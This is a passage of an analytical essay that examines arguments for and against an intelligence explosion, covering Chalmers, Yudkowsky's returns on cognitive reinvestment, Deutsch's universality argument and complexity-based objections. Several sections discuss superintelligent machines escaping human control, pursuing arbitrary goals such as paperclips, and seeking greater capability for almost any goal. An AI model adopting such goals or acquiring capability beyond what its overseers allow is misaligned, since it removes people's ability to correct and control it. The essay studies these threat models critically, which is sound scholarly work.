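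Once a model has learned what human culture can teach it, however, it has to get anything new from proofs, experiments or other experience. This is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check, and why METR still found it weaker at judgement than at coding. AI also still struggles with physical work, and robots succeeded at only a small fraction of household tasks in 2026. This is evidence against a machine that can do everything people do, but much weaker evidence against one that designs other machines.

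Chollet's claim that civilisation designs minds is still a good description of how AI develops. Companies with large staffs build the best systems, relying on chip factories and decades of published research. But the claim is now a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because AI has become part of the civilisation that does the designing. If machines took over most of that work, the claim would still be true, but it would give no reason to expect the process to stay slow.

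### LeCun against Hassabis

On a podcast in December 2025, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he considers human intelligence highly specialised and its apparent generality an illusion. As one example, he said that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play, and that machines are far better.

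Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he says a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

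A home computer from the 1980s would meet Hassabis's theoretical standard, because with unlimited time and memory it could run any program that a modern supercomputer can. Yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. His point about hunter-gatherers is much better, because it concerns what people have actually learned to do with limited time and memory, which is far more varied than what any other animal has learned.

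LeCun and his co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. The fraction is tiny, but it would be tiny for any physical system. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts would typically take 2^300 bits to write out. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no brain or computer could store it. If this is what makes humans specialised, then every possible mind is specialised, and the word doesn't distinguish people from any possible machine.

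Chess is a more informative example because it is a structured problem that cheap computers handle well. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at it only by human standards. They are right, but their point makes superhuman machines easier to believe in, since it shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible.

### Superhuman without being general

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. They define this as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

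Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons to prefer specialists. A system with a finite amount of energy would have almost none for each task if it tried to learn infinitely many. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers concentrated on one scientific problem. They think a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would probably do each less well than a specialist.

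But nobody needs a machine to learn infinitely many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also allow that one system might match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. To its users, that system would be general, and having a thousand specialised mechanisms instead of one all-purpose mechanism wouldn't stop it from outperforming people.

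Part of the disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that any definition of general intelligence that covers only human tasks is contradictory. Yet people often use "general" for things with a limited scope. A general store doesn't sell everything, but it sells a wider range of goods than a shoe shop. Chollet had moved closer to this usage by 2019, when he described human intelligence as general in a limited sense and defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to his, except that they object to the word "general" and to using humans as the benchmark.

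The measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose avoids one problem with IQ, because learning time has a true zero. However, it doesn't determine which tasks to include. They limit new tasks to those with "utility" but don't define the term, so somebody still has to decide which skills matter, much as somebody has to choose a reference machine for Legg and Hutter's measure.

The proposal drops generality but keeps superhuman ability. It differs from Good's ultraintelligent machine mainly in that a system need not be better than people at everything at once, as long as it can learn to be better at any particular task. That difference would shrink if the system's owners could afford to train a separate copy for each task. Designing AI systems is a task that humans do, so a superhuman adaptable intelligence could, by definition, learn to do it better than they can, and that is the only ability Good's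 argument requires. LeCun still doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, and he thinks people who expect it within a year or two are deluded.

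## Can the argument be restated without the word intelligence?

In 2010 Chalmers first set Good's argument out in terms of intelligence, then tried to show that it works without the word.

### The version with intelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

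1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows far more time than Bostrom's 18-month curve.

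Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Copying a human brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that can be improved in this way, or to lead to one. Developers did use machine learning to build the best systems of 2026.

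The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself, and it relies on the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can build is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, this machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than their best, which is the first machine itself. After 49 such steps, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold.

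Chalmers says the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because each gain leads to a smaller one. However, the argument still works if the thesis holds for just one type of system over enough generations.

### A capacity that amplifies itself

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single property, or that a concept made for humans extends to machines. To avoid depending on either assumption, Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. (His G is not the psychologists' g.) G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and H is one that people care about, such as the ability to do science. The argument becomes:

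1. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves. Among the successors of those systems, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system they can create.
2. G *loosely tracks* H, meaning that a high enough level of G brings any given level of H.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, both G and H will far exceed human levels.

Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. A program that is better than people at programming could write an even better one, and so on. If reasoning ability improves along with programming ability, it will explode too. This version of the argument doesn't require us to decide whether a parrot is more intelligent than an octopus, or whether the program is more intelligent than its author.

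Loose tracking is a weak requirement, though. Suppose that G grows by 10 per cent per generation and that a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, as in one of Chalmers's illustrations. H then rises a hundredfold in 73 generations. Suppose instead that each tenfold rise in G adds only as much H as a human has. H still has no limit, so the second premise remains true, but H takes about 2,400 generations to reach a hundred times the human level.

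The choice of scale is also a problem. Chalmers acknowledges that his original argument could fail if somebody rescaled intelligence, for example by taking logarithms, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions. His formal restatement requires only that a measure of G put systems in the right order, though he mentions that one might require more. Suppose people score 1 on a programming test, no possible system can score above 2, and each machine designs a successor that closes half the remaining gap. The scores are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. If we replace each score s with 1/(2 − s), the same machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8. The order hasn't changed, but G now doubles every generation and grows without limit, even though no machine can score above 2 on the original test.

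So an explosion in G means little by itself. The argument is interesting only if H is something that matters on its own scale, such as the number of diseases cured or the time needed to design a chip.

### Prinz, Nunn and the superteacher

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on Chalmers's paper in 2012. Thorstad lists two of the contributors, the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, among critics who doubt that general intelligence is a cogent concept. In his published reply to Prinz and Nunn, Chalmers discusses other objections.

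In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz objects that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. According to Chalmers, the objection relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings would create so many simulated people that we are probably among them, and they would probably destroy us before we could build an AI++ that threatened them.

Chalmers answers that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved, by the million, and collect the statistics at the end. They would then have little reason to fear what the simulated people were building. Prinz also thinks that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us first. Chalmers replies that he is content to show what will happen absent defeaters. That reply is consistent, but the more likely the defeaters are, the less we can learn from his conclusion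 about the future.

Nunn objects that human intelligence depends on culture, which he fears AI will lack. His objection resembles Chollet's argument, and Chalmers replies, as he did to Heylighen, that designers can build culture into AI. Levy also considers cumulative culture in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, but his conclusion is more moderate than Nunn's. He thinks that, depending on how we define "singularity", it is either less likely than many people believe or likely to take a form that doesn't threaten us.

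Chalmers also replies more generally that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with processing information. A critic who thinks intelligence is really understanding can put "understanding" into the premises, and systems with more of it should be able to create systems with more still. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be distorted by their own point of view. Chalmers similarly answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter.

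But putting a new word into the argument doesn't make its premises true. Chalmers gives an example that came from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, since their brains have limits. The argument has the same form as Good's, and whether an argument of this form succeeds depends on whether the particular capacity amplifies itself.

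The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest to this issue in the symposium when he objected that ever-smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each new machine as more intelligent than its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. That answers the logical objection, but the problem now lies in the premise that such machines will keep appearing, which depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on this thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it.

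### Turing and the average human

Thorstad did concentrate on the thesis, more than a decade later. Chalmers had offered little evidence for it. He wrote that gains of 10 per cent would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. He gave the example of Alan Turing, whose ability as a designer he thought was only a relatively small amount above an average person's, yet the result was "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance".

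Thorstad objects first that this example is a single point on a curve. He grants that at some moment in the history of computing, a small improvement in the designer brought a large improvement in the design, but an explosion requires this to stay true over many generations. Turing also worked at the beginning, when diminishing returns were least likely to show because no one had yet used up the easy ideas or run short of resources.

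Thorstad's second objection is that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but far less able to design a computer. If so, greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater design ability, though the thesis claims it does.

Chalmers could reply that his restated argument doesn't mention intelligence, so we should read the example as being about design ability throughout. Thorstad anticipates this reply and says the example then fails. It would have to show that a small difference in design ability between two people led to a large difference in the design ability of their machines. But it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's own designs are good evidence that the difference between him and an average person was large.

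Both objections are sound. The comparison with "nothing of importance" is also misleading for a reason Thorstad doesn't mention. If one high jumper can clear 2 metres and another only 1.99, that centimetre decides which of them clears a bar set at 2 metres, but it doesn't follow that small gains in jumping generally have large effects. Building the first computer may have been a similar threshold.

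Chalmers claimed only that there is "some plausibility" in the thesis, and he called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles of this type. Better evidence has become possible since he wrote, because some AI systems can now do design work. A laboratory could give two systems of different ability the same budget, have each develop a successor, and compare how well the successors can develop systems of their own. One experiment would give only one point on the curve, but a laboratory could repeat it with each generation.

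### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the return on cognitive reinvestment is, instead of asking what intelligence is. An AI, or a population of AIs and people, can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. The return is the gain from doing this.

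He illustrates this with the first nuclear chain reaction that people created, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases others, and k is the average number that go on to cause another split. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it stays above 1 the number of neutrons grows exponentially. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. They would have doubled every tenth of a second if about 0.6 per cent of them had not come out late, from the further breakdown of the fragments. The speed of the reaction therefore depended both on the size of the return and on the delay before it arrived. (Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that minds behave like uranium.)

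The proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that k, the ratio of each gain to the one before it, is at least 1. If a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent and then one of 2.5 per cent, k is 0.5. Even when k is slightly less than 1, the gains can add up to a large total before they fade. With a k of 0.9, a first gain of one unit eventually yields ten units in total.

Yudkowsky describes three positions:

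- *Fizzle.* Exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains, so k is below 1. If the return on a million units of work is its logarithm to base 10, the AI gains 6 units. Adding those 6 to the original million raises the return to about 6.000003, and the process is effectively over.
- *Combustion.* The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, so k is a little above 1. Machines gradually join in and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a small part.
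- *Explosion.* People have never been able to spend the profits of science on bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or buying more hardware, so k might be far above 1, with very short delays.

Which position is right depends on evidence about research and computing, and none of them begins with a definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks a definition shouldn't come first. A scientist who asks why fire is hot can point to the bright orange stuff coming out of a pile of sticks. "The release of phlogiston" would have been a bad definition of fire because it builds a theory into the question, and the theory was false. He has his own definition of intelligence but suspects it isn't very useful here because it doesn't correspond closely to anything in the historical record.

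Sceptics can also win easily through their choice of definition. Yudkowsky cites a definition under which a machine improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity rises while it is cut off from the world. Self-improvement in this sense is provably very slow, but a machine could invent powerful technologies without it. In the symposium, the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord similarly required AI++ to belong to a more powerful mathematical class than any ordinary computer. Chalmers replied that if human minds are equivalent to ordinary computers, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary greatly within it.

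Yudkowsky's approach still has a gap because the thing he describes as growing, "cognitive problem-solving capability", has no unit, whereas anyone with the right instrument can count neutrons. The same series of machines has a k of 0.5 on one of the scales for the programming test above and more than 1 on the other. His k has a definite value only for something that people can count or time.

### AI research as the capacity

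The ability to do AI research is the obvious candidate. With that as G, the argument for an explosion that matters has four premises:

1. People can build systems that are better at AI research than people are.
2. Each of those systems can build a successor that is better at AI research by at least as large a margin.
3. Enough ability at AI research brings great ability at other things, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
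4. Nothing stops the systems from doing the work.

This version has a great advantage over Good's because we can observe the capacity. We can measure how many months a laboratory takes to reach a given result with a fixed supply of chips, or how much it costs to train a model of a given quality. If replacing human researchers with a new system halves the time needed, we can check whether that system's successor halves it again.

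Kevin Kelly's objection also has much less force against this version. A machine could misread clocks, fail at most freelance jobs and still make the first two premises true. Such weaknesses would matter only if they made it worse at AI research. That research is also a bundle of skills, and METR found models weaker at judgement than at coding. OpenAI's records of completed research tasks don't show how well its agents would choose what to research. Still, the bundle is much smaller than "intelligence", and its skills all contribute to building AI systems, so we can judge them together by how good those systems are.

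The drawback is that the third premise now needs its own argument. For Good, it followed from his definition, but a machine that surpasses people at AI research might be unable to negotiate a contract. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it. The general factor in AI benchmarks is some evidence that abilities rise together, but it doesn't show that improving one would improve the rest.

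Chalmers offers a second route from G to H. A system need not have an ability if it can create another system that does. In his extreme example, being a good designer probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might help the system design happy ones. The same reasoning is more convincing for AI research, since the purpose of the field is to give machines abilities they lack. A superhuman AI researcher with no talent for persuasion could train a model that had it.

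How well this works depends on what the researcher has to learn from. AlphaFold's designers could train it on protein structures that laboratories had already measured. A persuasive system could test different messages on many people, if its owners gave it access to them. Wars and international negotiations are rare, slow and unlike one another, so even a brilliant researcher might have too little evidence to train a great strategist. Chemistry and medicine fall in between, because a researcher can get new evidence but has to wait for experiments. The third premise therefore makes a separate claim about each field, and an advocate who has defended it for chemistry still has to defend it for strategy.

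Chalmers worried most about the fourth premise. He thought the most likely obstacles to an explosion were people deciding against it or machines lacking the motivation to create successors. Yudkowsky puts motives aside at first and asks how fast a system could improve if it tried. If it could improve only slowly, he says, there is little point in designing machines that hold back. He also thinks most goals would give a machine a reason to become more capable, since greater capability helps achieve almost any goal.

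### Does "intelligence" change its meaning halfway?

Writers who use the intelligence explosion to argue that AI could destroy humanity usually add the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. A machine could be superintelligent and care only about making paperclips. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, argue that the word "intelligence" has a different sense in the orthogonality thesis than in the argument for the explosion.

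According to Müller and Cannon, the claim that machines will pass us and escape our control relies on *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and whether they are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals one already has. An argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises. If both premises use the word in the same sense, Müller and Cannon say, at least one is false.

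The charge is fair against anyone who starts from Good's definition. Moral philosophy is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities would also far surpass them in moral philosophy. It would be strange to assume without argument that such a machine would never question the value of paperclips. Thorstad mentions a related worry that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, but he adds that this would challenge the thesis only if the machine also had suitable moral motivation.

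One reply is that understanding a moral argument is different from being moved by it. A historian can master a religion's doctrines without following them. Yudkowsky argues for the orthogonality thesis by describing how to build a counterexample to its denial. If a machine can work out which actions would lead to more paperclips, a designer only has to connect the answer to whatever controls its actions. The machine could consider changing its goal, but it would judge that change, like any other action, by how many paperclips would result. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understands morality is necessarily motivated by it. They would reject this description, but they would have to explain which part of the machine the designer couldn't build.

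A second reply is that "general" can mean two things. Müller and Cannon use it to describe a mind that evaluates its own goals, but it can also describe one that works in many domains. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, which is general in the second sense and purely instrumental. He also states the orthogonality thesis for "instrumentally rational" agents, so he uses the same sense in both places.

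Müller and Cannon could still ask why instrumental intelligence should explode. In the version about AI research, the answer is that designing a better learning algorithm requires finding means to an end and doesn't obviously require asking whether the end is worthwhile. Researchers do have to decide which questions are worth their time, but they can choose the ones whose answers would most help them build a better system. If that is right, the first two premises are about instrumental ability, and a machine could satisfy them whatever its final goals were.

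The equivocation charge therefore fails against a careful version of the argument, but that version gives less support to the fear of catastrophe. Its definition of superintelligence no longer implies a machine that can outwit people in politics or war, so proponents must show that AI research leads to those abilities too. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish this, and it is only a claim about which minds are possible, not about whether developers would build a machine with dangerous goals. Whether an explosion would happen is also a separate question, and the answer wouldn't change even if Müller and Cannon were entirely right.

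## Do the limits of computation put a ceiling just above humans?

A machine that did AI research better than people would still be a computer, and computer scientists have proved a good deal about what computers can't do. Critics base two objections on these results. One is that all computers, including brains, can do the same things in principle, so no machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The other is that many important problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra intelligence would make little difference to what anyone can solve.

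### Deutsch's argument from universality

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any calculation that any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. A person with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper is universal too, because following the rules takes no special talent.

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, concludes that machines could never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he divides his argument into hardware and software. He argues that the brain is universal hardware, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run, and people can add more of both. If a computer can think faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

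The software half concerns ideas that we might be unable to grasp even with extra hardware. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that if such an idea required a special part of the brain, that part would itself be a computer, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest. An artificial device could produce the same signals, and a person fitted with it would be able to grasp the idea.

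Even if all of this is right, it is hardly an objection to superintelligence. Deutsch concludes that people could match any machine after enough additions to their brains, which is compatible with machines, or heavily modified people, far surpassing everyone alive today. He also accepts that speed matters, since an unaided person couldn't finish some problems within the age of the universe. His statement of the universality of computation on the Oxford Martin School website includes the condition that the computer has "enough time and memory".

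Deutsch told Patel that someone could probably program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, two creatures can have the same range in principle and still differ in practice as much as apes and people do now. Deutsch would say that this gap is in the software, because people already have a program that can create any explanation and apes don't. But it is hard to know whether the human program has blind spots because, as a commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* observes, no human could check for an idea that no human can think of. Deutsch answers that anyone who claims such a limit should explain why it exists. That is a fair demand if the supposed limit is a concept that humans mysteriously can't form, but limits of time and memory need no further explanation.

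### Time, memory and an ant with notebooks

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates what universality leaves out. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might work out human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed. Even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant.

The same is true of a person who imitates a machine by hand. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person follows its rules at one position a minute. That person would need almost two years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's work. The resulting move might be brilliant, but the person might have no idea why.

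Bostrom's book distinguishes a *speed superintelligence*, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a *quality superintelligence*, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would get through a 50-year career in about 44 hours. Deutsch's argument doesn't count against speed superintelligence, because it applies only to quality. Even limits of quality can come from limits of quantity, as another comment on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* points out, because a finite memory restricts which theories a mind can entertain. People can repeat only about three to seven digits backwards. They could study an idea that depended on thirty facts at once by writing it down and working through it in pieces, but they might never have come up with it on their own.

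A real example comes from recent mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Specialists confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

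In Deutsch's sense, a person could check the proof too, since each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. At one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, checking it would take more than two years. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but that he expects the proof to become massively simpler.

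If he is right, mathematicians will eventually understand this proof, as Deutsch would predict. But a machine helped to find it first, and mathematicians could remain permanently behind machines even if they eventually understood everything the machines found. The machine's advantage may have been mainly speed. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, and if he can repair its remaining problems, one person was able to prove the theorem without a machine's help. Memory may have mattered more for OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the proof used many ideas people had toyed with but perhaps hadn't had the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to put together.

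### Problems that grow faster than computers

According to the objection from complexity, machines may be faster and have more memory than humans, but this helps them only a little. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest route through 10 cities and back to the start. There are 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Faster exact methods exist, but the running time of every known one grows exponentially in the worst case.

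P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, such as whether there is a route shorter than a given length. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that they are different and that many problems in NP really are hard.

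The novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning in 2014 to argue against the idea that an AI could become godlike almost instantly. He noted that computing power per dollar had grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry was still hard, because even its fastest and least accurate methods take on the order of N² steps for a problem of size N. If designing minds were also an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

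Gwern says he can't work out exactly what model Naam had in mind, and points out that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. Naam's 70 per cent probably comes from a square root. If a mind of level N can solve design problems up to difficulty N, and building a mind of level M has difficulty M², then a mind of level 2 can build one of at most level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2. But by that rule, the human team, at level 1, could only have built a machine of level 1, so the AI in Naam's example could not exist.

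Naam's second post used a more consistent model by one of his readers, in which a designer of level 1 can build a mind of level 2. If difficulty is still N², each generation's level is then twice the square root of the previous generation's level. The middle column of this table follows that rule. In the last column, each generation of designers also has twice the computing power of the one before, which doubles the difficulty they can manage.

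| Designed by | Same computing power each time | Twice the computing power each time |
|---|---|---|
| The human team (level 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The first machine | 2.83 | 4 |
| The second machine | 3.36 | 8 |
| The third machine | 3.67 | 16 |
| Eventual limit | 4 | None |

With fixed resources, progress converges, as Naam concluded, but the limit is a machine four times as capable as the entire team that started the process, which is well above the human level. With growing resources, capability can double in every generation despite the same N² difficulty, as long as the hardware keeps doubling. Naam's chart left out the general improvement of computers over time. He also considered exponential difficulty, under which the gains shrink much faster and doubling the hardware would help far less.

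### Myhrvold's mathematicians and Felten's chess players

In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argues that some mathematical problems are provably so complicated that they will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He concludes that people who can advance the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. He gives the example of NASA, which came to employ many more programmers and mathematicians after digital computers took over arithmetic than it had ever had human calculators.

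But a problem that is hard for every computer is no easier for a person, so the existence of hard problems doesn't ensure that people will be the best at solving them, only that there will always be work to do. Gwern adds that Myhrvold mentions chess and Go as games in which machines are already superhuman, although both are computationally hard in the way that is supposed to protect mathematicians. By 2025, Myhrvold was less sceptical about AI. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that he thought AI would reach the human level after a few "miracles", at least one of which would let it create a new abstract concept and reason about it.

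Ed Felten makes the argument more carefully in a second post for Princeton CITP. He asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess, where exponential growth in computing power brought only a steady rise in ratings. If machine intelligence improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, a machine at level 1,000 would improve only three times as fast as one at level 10. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, it would increase 15-fold, compared with 10-fold for linear growth.

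This would rule out an explosion without ruling out machines far above the human level. Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines works this way, though he doesn't claim to know it, and he says people who predict an explosion have to explain why it doesn't. His model depends on a meaningful scale of intelligence as much as theirs does. He defends his choice of chess ratings mainly by pointing out that players adopted them long before anyone was arguing about AI.

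### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern fills in the steps that an argument from complexity needs if it is to show that AI won't matter much:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
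5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together.
8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Gwern thinks each of the first five is questionable or false.

The claim that most tasks are difficult rests on the difficulty of general problems, but the cases people actually face can be much easier. A problem can be classed as difficult because of a few very hard cases that rarely come up. Quicksort, a common way to sort lists, is slower than merge sort in the worst case but usually faster. Finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions is a standard example of a problem that is hard in general. Yet Gwern cites a program that, after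 some preparation, took 14.5 seconds to find a solution with 19.9 million variables.

A nearly perfect answer is often good enough, too. People have solved the travelling salesman problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which is less than half a kilometre extra on a route of 1,000 kilometres. Similarly, AlphaFold can predict the structures of many natural proteins without solving every case of the general protein folding problem, which Naam gave as an example of exponential difficulty.

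These are good counterexamples, but the travelling salesman example also supports the sceptic's case. If a program from 2007 found a route within 0.05 per cent of the best possible one, no machine can shorten that route by more than about 0.05 per cent. A problem can leave little room for improvement because it is nearly solved, as well as because it is too hard to solve.

Approximation also fails for some problems. An almost correct password does not work, and cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. Gwern answers that a capable agent can change the problem. The US National Security Agency has got around good encryption by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and tapping cables. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor.

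### How much a faster machine can solve

Gwern challenges the claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger tasks. He points out that complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of a problem, but not how fast a particular computer or program does each step. Specialised chips and careful programming can make the same calculation many times faster, and a rich agent can buy more computers.

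How much this helps depends on the problem. Suppose an agent can just about solve a problem of size 100, and then gets 1,000 times as much computing power:

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest size it can now solve |
|---|---|
| n | 100,000 |
| n² | About 3,160 |
| n³ | 1,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 |

The premise is right for the last kind of problem. Another thousandfold increase would add only 10 more, so the faster hardware Gwern appeals to helps little against exponential growth, and he has to rely on approximation and luck with the particular cases. But the premise fails for the N² problems in Naam's main example, where the faster agent can solve cases more than 30 times as large.

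### Small advantages that accumulate

The claim that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards is false in a race, which may be won by a fraction of a second. Gwern also mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue, so saving the last 1 or 2 per cent of costs could give one a major advantage.

Gwern argues from animal brains too. A mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat, yet it would be odd to call the mouse 284 times smarter than the fly. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, but humans still remade the planet. The example is suggestive, though elephants have three times as many neurons as people, which he attributes to their large bodies. Human success also depended on culture, so we can't attribute all of it to a small difference between brains.

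His best case is chess, where we can do the sums. Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882 and the program Komodo had 3,358 in 2016, a lead of 476 points. The program's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

If we treat that as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, with no draws, the program wins a five-game match whenever it wins at least three games:

0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² = 0.998

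Carlsen would win about one match in 500. In reality, many games would be draws, so an expected score of 0.94 could mean that the program won 88 per cent of games and drew the rest. Carlsen could then avoid losing the match only by drawing all five games, which would almost never happen.

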